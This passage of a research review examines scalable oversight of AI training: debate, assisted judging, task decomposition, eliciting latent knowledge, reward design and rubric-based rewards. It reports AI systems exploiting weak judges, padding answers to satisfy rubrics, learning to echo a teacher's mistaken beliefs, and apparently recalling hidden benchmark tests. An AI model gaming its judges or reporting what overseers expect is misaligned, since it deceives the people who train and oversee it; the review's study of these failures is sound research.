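Three more recent trials made the same comparison with other kinds of help. Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The participants could consult an AI system, which they knew was usually right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed more than 420 people the two answers that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini ranked most likely, with explanations. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had people check sentences written by the company's Gemini chatbot, using search results and quotations that an AI fact-checker had selected. The figures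 for the last two trials cover only the cases where the AI was least confident.

| Trial | People unaided | People with help | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues | 55% | 71% | 75% |
| Xu and colleagues | 28.4% | 38.3% | 37.7% |
| Jain and colleagues | 69.3% | 73.3% | 60.5% |

The help made people more accurate in all three trials, but they clearly beat the AI only in the last, where they had also beaten it without help. In Xu and colleagues' trial, people with help led the AI by less than one question out of 122. The suggestions raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI's answer was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. So people gained mostly by accepting correct answers rather than by catching mistakes.

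Jain and colleagues tried nine ways of presenting the fact-checker's work, and only the search results with quotations significantly improved accuracy. When people also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict, they did worse than unaided people on the sentences it had misjudged. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, warns that a rater given the answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI.

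Jain and colleagues got their best result by using the AI's verdict when its confidence was high and a majority vote of people with the selected evidence when it wasn't. This combination was right for 91.3% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% when the people had no help. However, the people with help came from a pool that had already practised the task. In a later round, the combination reached 90.3%, and the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing people the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence in that round made them significantly less accurate than people with no help.

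In a study by Xu and colleagues, the same division of work raised accuracy only slightly, from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%. People were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence poorly predicted which ones those were.

### Debate before a human judge

The strongest early result for debate came from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 21 human judges answered questions about stories they couldn't see, after reading arguments from AI systems that had access to the text. For comparison, judges also questioned a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time.

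Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on people with strong beliefs. They chose 68 judges with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to assess factual claims about it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics, with 507 people in total. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about their topic.

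| Trial | Before and after a debate | Before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% → 88% | 60% → 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

(In the first row, 60% is the score of people who answered without any help.)

Debate did better than a single adviser in every trial, but a single adviser who is wrong half the time is easy to beat. The final accuracy in the 2026 trial, 57.6%, is also low. With two possible answers, the judges began below chance and would have improved just by guessing. With roughly 100 people per experiment, guessing could easily produce that score. Several of the AI models that Carro and colleagues tested as judges got between 85% and 93% right without any debate. In Khan and colleagues' study, a language model that could read the story got 92.5% right, which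 was also better than the people who judged the debates.

Khan and colleagues' judges may have scored highly because they had reliable evidence. The debaters could quote the story, and a software tool marked which quotations were genuine. Rahman and colleagues' debaters also cited sources, but the debaters in the 2026 trial had no special access to the facts. Jain and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Their own version, which showed people one argument on each side, did significantly worse than showing the search results and quotations without the arguments.

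Debate may be most useful for catching an AI's mistakes. Half of the participants in Recchia and colleagues' study read AI-written arguments for both answers before they questioned the AI. They were 73% accurate overall, compared with 69% for the other half and 75% for the AI itself. But they did better than the other half on the questions the AI got wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that analysis, so another study would need to confirm the result.

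A developer could also favour the judgements people are most confident in. In the 2026 trial, the accuracy of group votes weighted by each person's confidence rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up little more than a quarter of the sample. Training on their answers alone would give more accurate labels, but mostly for questions that people found easy to decide.

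### Breaking the task into parts

Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini divide each question into about nine smaller ones, answer those it had high confidence in and leave the rest to people. The model then combined all the answers. The results were 25 points more accurate than those of unaided people on questions about long stories and 10 points more accurate on questions about facts that people could look up, but almost 42 points less accurate on graduate-level science questions. These figures are rough because the 122 questions were spread across eight collections, an average of about 15 each.

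Dividing the task into subquestions made no difference on three sets of questions about detecting deception. The researchers attribute this to how the model chose the subquestions. Given a suspicious conversation about gardening, for example, it produced subquestions about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. The person answering the subquestions needs little understanding of the whole task, but whoever divides it, in this case the model, must know what matters.

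A more careful experiment by Recchia and colleagues also found no benefit. They hired 106 freelancers, who spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online after seeing GPT-4's answer. Half also got a list of smaller questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check that answer. The freelancers with the list scored 73%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 75%. In both groups, the research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones.

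Showing people the steps can at least change how much they trust the AI. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), people checked claims they could verify through three smaller facts. Jain and colleagues report that such workflows can reduce blind trust but may also lead people to reject good advice.

Another option is to divide the work by expertise. A heart specialist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to say that the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows that developers can use such judgements to test and train an AI system. Each judgement is within a field the expert understands, but it carries little information, since ruling out one of four options only raises the chance of a correct guess from 25% to 33%.

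### Persuasion without understanding

A skilled advocate can change a judge's mind without helping them understand the question. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which AI systems persuaded people more effectively than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. The AI's advantage came from supplying more information more quickly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it.

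The experiments measured persuasion, not whether people ended up closer to the truth. More information could help judges who can check it, but others may be impressed by how much there is. In Rahman and colleagues' trial, judges who started with the right answer switched about half the time when a single adviser argued for the wrong one.

Supporters of debate reply that both sides have equally persuasive advocates, so the truth can give the correct side an advantage. Khan and colleagues found some support for this using AI judges, which became more accurate as the debaters were made more persuasive, but less accurate as a single adviser was made more persuasive. They used the same story questions, with genuine quotations marked. If judges consistently favour a confident tone over a correct argument, two persuasive debaters could both learn to sound confident.

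Training a system on people's assisted judgements, which none of these trials did, would make it more likely to exploit such weaknesses. Carro and colleagues cite research in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. They also cite evidence that training through debate led to less exploitation of the reward than standard training on AI feedback. Debate may therefore reduce exploitation without eliminating it.

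*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises a study by Engels and colleagues (2025) that compared four oversight games, including a debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. Debate worked best for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the supervised system, but success rates in all four fell as the supervised system became stronger. The players were language models, so the rates don't apply directly to human teachers. But the trend matters more for people than for AI overseers, since people can't be replaced by a stronger version.

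### Blind spots and latent knowledge

An assistant can't point out a flaw that it doesn't detect. Saunders and colleagues trained a single model both to write summaries and to criticise them, so that the critic could detect any mistake the writer could. But the critic would miss any mistake the writer couldn't detect. Two copies of one model in a debate have the same limitation.

The obvious remedy is to use different models. Carro and colleagues tested this with panels of seven AI judges that discussed each debate. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when the judges were different models, but not when they were copies of one model. Different developers may still train on similar data, so their models could share some mistakes. People can also notice things that AI systems miss. In one of Xu and colleagues' deception tasks, people were better than the AI at spotting attempts to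 manipulate someone, though worse at spotting technical threats.

Even an assistant that recognises a flaw may not report it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave the name "eliciting latent knowledge" to the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. Suppose developers train an assistant to say whether the robot is holding the ball, and reward it when its answers match the teacher's. The assistant could learn to report what it knows about the ball, or to predict what the teacher would conclude from the video. Both strategies give the same answers on every clip that the teacher judges correctly. In the clip of the hovering hand, the teacher wrongly concludes that the robot is holding the ball, so only the second strategy earns the reward.

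Leaving out the clips that might fool the teacher would remove the reward for repeating the teacher's mistakes. But both strategies would then do equally well in training, so developers couldn't tell from the results which one the assistant had learned.

Saunders and colleagues found a related gap in their own models, which could often identify an answer as flawed but not write a convincing critique of it. The researchers saw no clear sign that the gap narrowed in larger models. The models may have been unable to put the problem into words, so the gap doesn't show that they were hiding anything. These models date from 2022, and current ones write much better, so the size of the gap has probably changed.

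Debate is one possible solution, because an opponent can win by revealing the flaw, but it works only if the opponent knows about the flaw and the judge can recognise it once someone points it out. Another is to read the assistant's knowledge from its internal activations, as Lang and Forré suggest, instead of relying on what it says. Developers could test either method on clips for which a second camera shows what happened. Success on those clips would be encouraging, but it wouldn't guarantee honest answers about work that nobody can check.

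### Help for a teacher whose aims are unsettled

Facts can help people discover what they want. Someone who asks for a summary of a medical study may not have thought about side effects until a critic points out that the summary omits them. If they then decide that side effects matter, the critic has helped them form a criterion they endorse.

The critic also influences which criteria people consider. Most of the AI-written critiques in Saunders and colleagues' experiment were about things the summary had left out, and whether an omission matters depends on what the reader wants. People who saw the critiques rated AI-written summaries 4.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.6 for those who didn't. The lower ratings may be more accurate, because the critiques did help people find real flaws. But the critic listed only faults, and an assistant that listed strengths might have raised the ratings.

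*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) cites growing evidence that people anchor on AI suggestions, giving answers close to what the AI proposed, and that suggestions can change their opinions. This is a particular problem for subjective questions. Suppose people are evenly split between two acceptable answers, and the AI always suggests the first. If 40% of people adopt its suggestion and the rest remain evenly split, the first answer gets 70% of the votes. The AI's agreement with people has risen from 50% to 70%, but it is no better at predicting what they would have chosen without the suggestion.

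Jain and colleagues argue that people will remain necessary partly because they are, by definition, more accurate than an AI about their own preferences. That argument is weaker if people's answers come from the AI's suggestions. Jain and colleagues also cite evidence that people rely on AI advice less blindly if they have to decide before seeing it. Deciding first would protect a preference the teacher already has, but a teacher without one may have only a guess to record.

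Researchers could test how much an assistant shapes people's aims by giving two groups the same outputs with accurate critiques from different assistants, one that stresses brevity and one that stresses completeness. Each group would then see the other group's critiques. If the groups still ended up with different criteria, part of the goals of a system trained on their feedback would have come from the assistant they saw first.

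## Whether other forms of feedback avoid the problem

A teacher who has an assistant's help still answers the usual question about which output is better. A developer could instead ask for a demonstration of the task, a written goal or a set of automatic tests. One of these might avoid the problem if it comes from the comparison format. But if the problem comes from relying on what people believe, the teacher's mistakes will show up in the demonstration, goal or tests instead.

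### Every kind of feedback as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, fit many kinds of feedback into one formula. They treat the teacher as choosing from a set of options, each of which stands for some behaviour of the robot:

P(c) = exp(β × G(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × G(ψ(c′)))

Here c is the teacher's choice, and the sum runs over every option c′ they could have chosen. The grounding function ψ translates an option into the behaviour it stands for. If there are two options and each is a clip that stands for itself, the formula is the standard choice model. Someone who switches a robot off has also made a choice, because they could have done nothing. The learner translates "off" into the robot stopping where it is and "nothing" into the robot carrying on, and infers that stopping was better.

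| Feedback | What the teacher chooses from | What the choice stands for | Belief that can mislead the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two clips | The clip itself | What happened in the clip |
| Demonstration | Everything the teacher could have shown | The behaviour shown | What is possible, and what it leads to |
| Physical correction | Every push the teacher could have given | The robot's path, bent to fit the push | Where the robot was heading |
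| Off switch | Switching off or doing nothing | Stopping or carrying on | What the robot was about to do |
| Instruction | Everything the teacher could have said | Any behaviour that fits the words | How the robot will understand the words |
| Written reward | Every reward the author could have written | What the robot does with it in training | How the robot will use the numbers, and where |

The first three columns follow Jeon and colleagues, and the last shows what the teacher can get wrong. Lang and colleagues note that their theory of perceived return is a special case of the same formula, with the teacher's belief as the grounding function, so the problem they describe is not limited to comparisons. For example, a teacher who mistakes the hovering hand for a grasp will leave the robot switched on, and a learner that interprets this literally will treat it as evidence that hovering is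 better than stopping.

Demonstrations avoid the camera trick because a teacher who guides the robot's arm to the ball doesn't have to judge what the robot did. But demonstrations have to be close to the best possible, as Lindner and El-Assady point out, and a novice who can't manage that may still be able to evaluate the task.

The learner also has to guess which options a demonstrator considered, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to worse inferences. Suppose a teacher shows a robot how to fetch a plain meal, worth 1, without knowing that the kitchen also makes a special one. Fetching nothing is worth 0, and β is 2. A teacher who knew the whole menu would demonstrate the plain meal 12% of the time if the special were worth 2, and 79% of the time if it were worth 0. Suppose the learner initially considers those two values equally likely and assumes that the teacher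 knew the menu. It becomes 87% confident that the special is worth 0 after one demonstration, and 98% confident after two, although the teacher has expressed no opinion about the special.

Jeon and colleagues suggest combining several kinds of feedback. In the environments they tested, demonstrations were the most informative at first, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning. Combining kinds of feedback helps most when they fail in different ways. But a teacher who wrongly believes the robot can leave the treasure grid by its left edge will go left when demonstrating and prefer clips that go left, so both kinds of feedback contain the same mistake.

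### Training without a reward model

Developers can also train a language model on comparisons without a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to do this in a single step, by making the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is simpler than reinforcement learning and did at least as well in the paper's tests, on models with up to 6 billion parameters.

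The method rests on a link between rewards and policies. RLHF usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The best policy under that penalty satisfies:

R(a) − R(b) = λ × [ln(π(a) / π₀(a)) − ln(π(b) / π₀(b))]

R is the reward, λ is the strength of the penalty, and π₀ and π are the probabilities of an output before and after training. DPO replaces the difference in reward in the choice formula with the right-hand side, then adjusts the policy until it predicts the teacher's choices.

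Those choices still contain the teacher's mistakes. In the robot example, the teacher picks hovering over doing nothing 86% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.8 under the formula (with β absorbed into the reward). If λ is 1 and the robot at first hovered as often as it did nothing, DPO would make it hover six times as often as it did nothing. With λ at 0.5, it would hover 37 times as often. Correct feedback would have left the two equally common.

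In its basic form, DPO may still reduce the danger that the system finds new tricks, because it uses a fixed set of comparisons and doesn't sample new outputs during training. But the system will learn any trick that the compared outputs already contain.

### Rewards that experts write

A written goal seems to avoid the problem of judging outputs. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested how well 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning, 17 of them PhD students, could write such a goal. Each participant had an hour to train a simulated agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was supposed to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and it became thirsty at random.

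Participants had to assign a reward to each of four conditions. The table shows the simplest correct answer and one participant's attempt.

| Condition | Simplest correct reward | One participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty but not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

The participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. Each reward is defensible for its own condition. But the agent adds the rewards up, so the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever. That earns 0.3 on almost every step, and the agent never has to walk back from the food hungry and thirsty.

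Altogether, 53% of the participants wrote rewards that failed to express the task. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards led to the right behaviour, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. Booth and colleagues found that the main cause was rating how good each condition is, which 83% of participants did. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

Trial and error didn't reliably help. Participants tried about four rewards each, and 97% added incentives that the agent didn't need. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and settled on one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had tried another that did much better with at least one standard learning algorithm.

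These people knew exactly what the agent was meant to do, so their errors came from turning that aim into numbers. A teacher who gives comparisons skips that step. An hour's work on one artificial task can't show how often professionals make such errors in practice, and people with more time might have noticed an agent that never left the water. But most real aims are harder to state than avoiding hunger, which could make errors more likely.

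### Treating a written reward as evidence

Rewards that work in some layouts and fail in others suggest that authors write with particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, had proposed that a robot should make use of this. Their robot treats the written reward as evidence about the true one, on the assumption that authors tend to write rewards that work well in the situations they considered:

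P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × G)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and G is the average true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in those situations.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a designer who writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, but the robot later comes to lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive in, because the designer never thought to penalise lava. On a map without lava, any value for it would have produced the same behaviour, so the written reward gives no information about lava. Under inverse reward design, the robot plans for the worst value that remains possible. If a shortcut across the lava saves 3 points and crossing it might be worth 0 or −10, the worst case is a net loss of 7, so the robot goes round.

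In simulations, this robot reliably avoided lava on simple maps. It had much more difficulty when software first classified each patch of ground as one of the types the designer had thought of. The researchers acknowledge that such caution also makes a robot avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold, and suggest having the robot ask the designer about them.

"Inverse Reward Design" includes no tests with human designers, and its model assumes that designers' errors have no consistent direction. Booth and colleagues see their own results as support for the method, but the results support it only partly. About one in six of their participants wrote rewards that failed even in the easiest layouts, and forgetting that rewards add up is a consistent error, which a learner would have to include in its model of the designer. The method also relies on the designer recognising good behaviour in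 testing. A designer who watched the robot hand through a single camera could approve a reward that made the hand hover in front of the object instead of grasping it.

Designers may find it easier to deal with one situation at a time. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets designers write a separate reward for each environment and treats all of them as evidence about one true reward. This reduced the designers' work and improved the results, though it can't cover an environment nobody thought to include.

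### Principles and rubrics

Words can express aims that are hard to put into numbers. A developer can write a principle, such as "admit when part of the task has failed", and have an AI system judge outputs by it. Rafailov and colleagues mention an early version of this approach, in which people supply only a written rubric and a language model labels the comparisons. Unlike a user who sees only part of the log, the model can read all of it.

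A principle still leaves a lot unsaid. Jeon and colleagues give the example of "Do not go into the water", which a robot can obey by never moving. A sensible listener knows that someone who wanted the robot to stay still would have said so. An AI judge may understand this too, but then the system learns the judge's interpretation, which the principle's author may never have checked.

Some recent training methods use a more detailed rubric, with a checklist of criteria for each request. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives a typical formula:

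score = Σ w_k × s_k / Σ w_k

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and s_k is 1 if an AI judge finds that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. Suppose a rubric for a medical question lists five facts, each with a weight of 1. A short, accurate answer that states four of them scores 0.80. A long answer that states all five and adds three false claims scores 1. If the rubric's author adds a criterion against false claims, also with a weight of 1, the two answers tie at 0.83. The accurate answer wins only if that criterion weighs more than 1. With a weight of 2, for example, it wins by 0.86 to 0.71. So the rubric's author must anticipate the fault and give it enough weight.

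*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found this kind of failure even with stronger judges that applied the rubric more accurately. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, but the same class of judges preferred the original model when they assessed overall quality without it. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) cites figures for this pattern from Mahmoud and colleagues. The judge with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of requests, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%.

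In that work, criteria that an answer meets by including something carried 90.2% of the weight. The trained model met more of these (42.5%, up from 27.6%) by writing longer answers with more claims, but did worse on criteria about what to leave out. It could also satisfy a safety criterion by adding a stock sentence about consulting a doctor. All the judges were AI models, so the experiment doesn't show how human readers would have ranked the answers.

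AI judges also make mistakes when they apply a rubric. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that a judge may still credit an answer with meeting a criterion after the researchers delete the passage that met it. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites evidence that systems learn to exploit the judge's biases.

Researchers have proposed several remedies. *RubricArmor* repairs faults in the rubric before training. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out some criteria at random at each step, so that the system doesn't train on a fixed checklist. *MetaRubric* revises the criteria in response to the system's errors. These methods may find requirements that the rubric's author forgot, but a requirement that an AI system rates as important isn't necessarily one the author would add. *MetaRubric* also preserves what the first rubric was meant to require, which is a sensible safeguard unless reading some outputs changes the author's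 criteria.

### Automatic tests

In programming, a developer can run the program and check the result instead of relying on a human judge. Fatigue and confident explanations don't affect a test's result, but whoever writes the test still has to decide what counts as correct.

Two audits of programming benchmarks show how often authors get this wrong. Both come from OpenAI, which has an interest in how people explain its own models' failures on these benchmarks. The audits examined tests that measure models after training, not tests used as training rewards.

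OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) is about a set of 500 problems from open-source software projects. The AI system receives a description of each problem and the existing code, but not the tests that check its solution. Three software engineers checked each problem when OpenAI selected the set in 2024. In a later audit, at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't consistently solve, and found serious faults in 59.4% of those problems.

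In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct program that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work beyond what was described. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two other faults that the original programmers had fixed at the same time.

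The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that its model had trouble with. It amounts to 82 problems, or at least 16% of the full set. Choosing problems this way also made the audit poorly suited to finding tests that were too easy, since a model would tend to pass those.

The later audit did find such tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examined the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that the company had recommended as a replacement. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed them, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). In 9.4% of all tasks, the problem the engineers reported most often was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The AI-assisted review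 found this problem in 4.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

If developers trained on these tests, the ones that are too strict would reject good programs and reward a system for guessing or remembering what the test writers had in mind. OpenAI saw signs of such remembering when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one task, the model's reasoning mentioned an option that the tests required but the task description left out, apparently recalled from the software's release notes.

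Tests that are too lenient are more dangerous than tests that are too strict, because they reward work that only looks finished, as in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment. But training on true correctness produced better programs in that experiment, so tests can greatly improve on a hurried human judge if they cover most of what matters.

### Which shortfalls each method reduces

The table compares how far each method helps a teacher who has trouble seeing what the system did, assessing it or stating a value.

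| Method | Seeing | Assessing | Stating a value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, including DPO | No help | No help | Helps |
| Demonstrations | Helps, since the teacher needn't watch the system | No help, since the teacher must do the task well | Helps |
| Written rewards | Helps if sensors record the relevant facts | Little help | Makes it harder |
| Inverse reward design | As for written rewards | Little help | Allows for some omissions |
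| Principles and rubrics | Helps if the judge sees the full record | Helps as far as the judge is competent | Helps with words, but the author must still set priorities |
| Automatic tests | Helps where a program can check the result | Helps within what the tests cover | No help with qualities that tests can't measure |

Principles and rubrics help somewhat with all three, but like automatic tests they depend on an author who can say in advance what matters. That is easy for a program that sorts a list. For a research report, a developer could test automatically whether the quotations are genuine and leave human teachers to judge whether the argument is good. The teachers would have more time for this because they would have fewer facts to check.

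Another advantage of written goals and tests, which the table leaves out, is that other people can read them. OpenAI's engineers found the unmentioned function name by comparing the tests with the description. A mistaken belief about a camera angle is much harder to find when it exists only as a pattern in thousands of comparisons.
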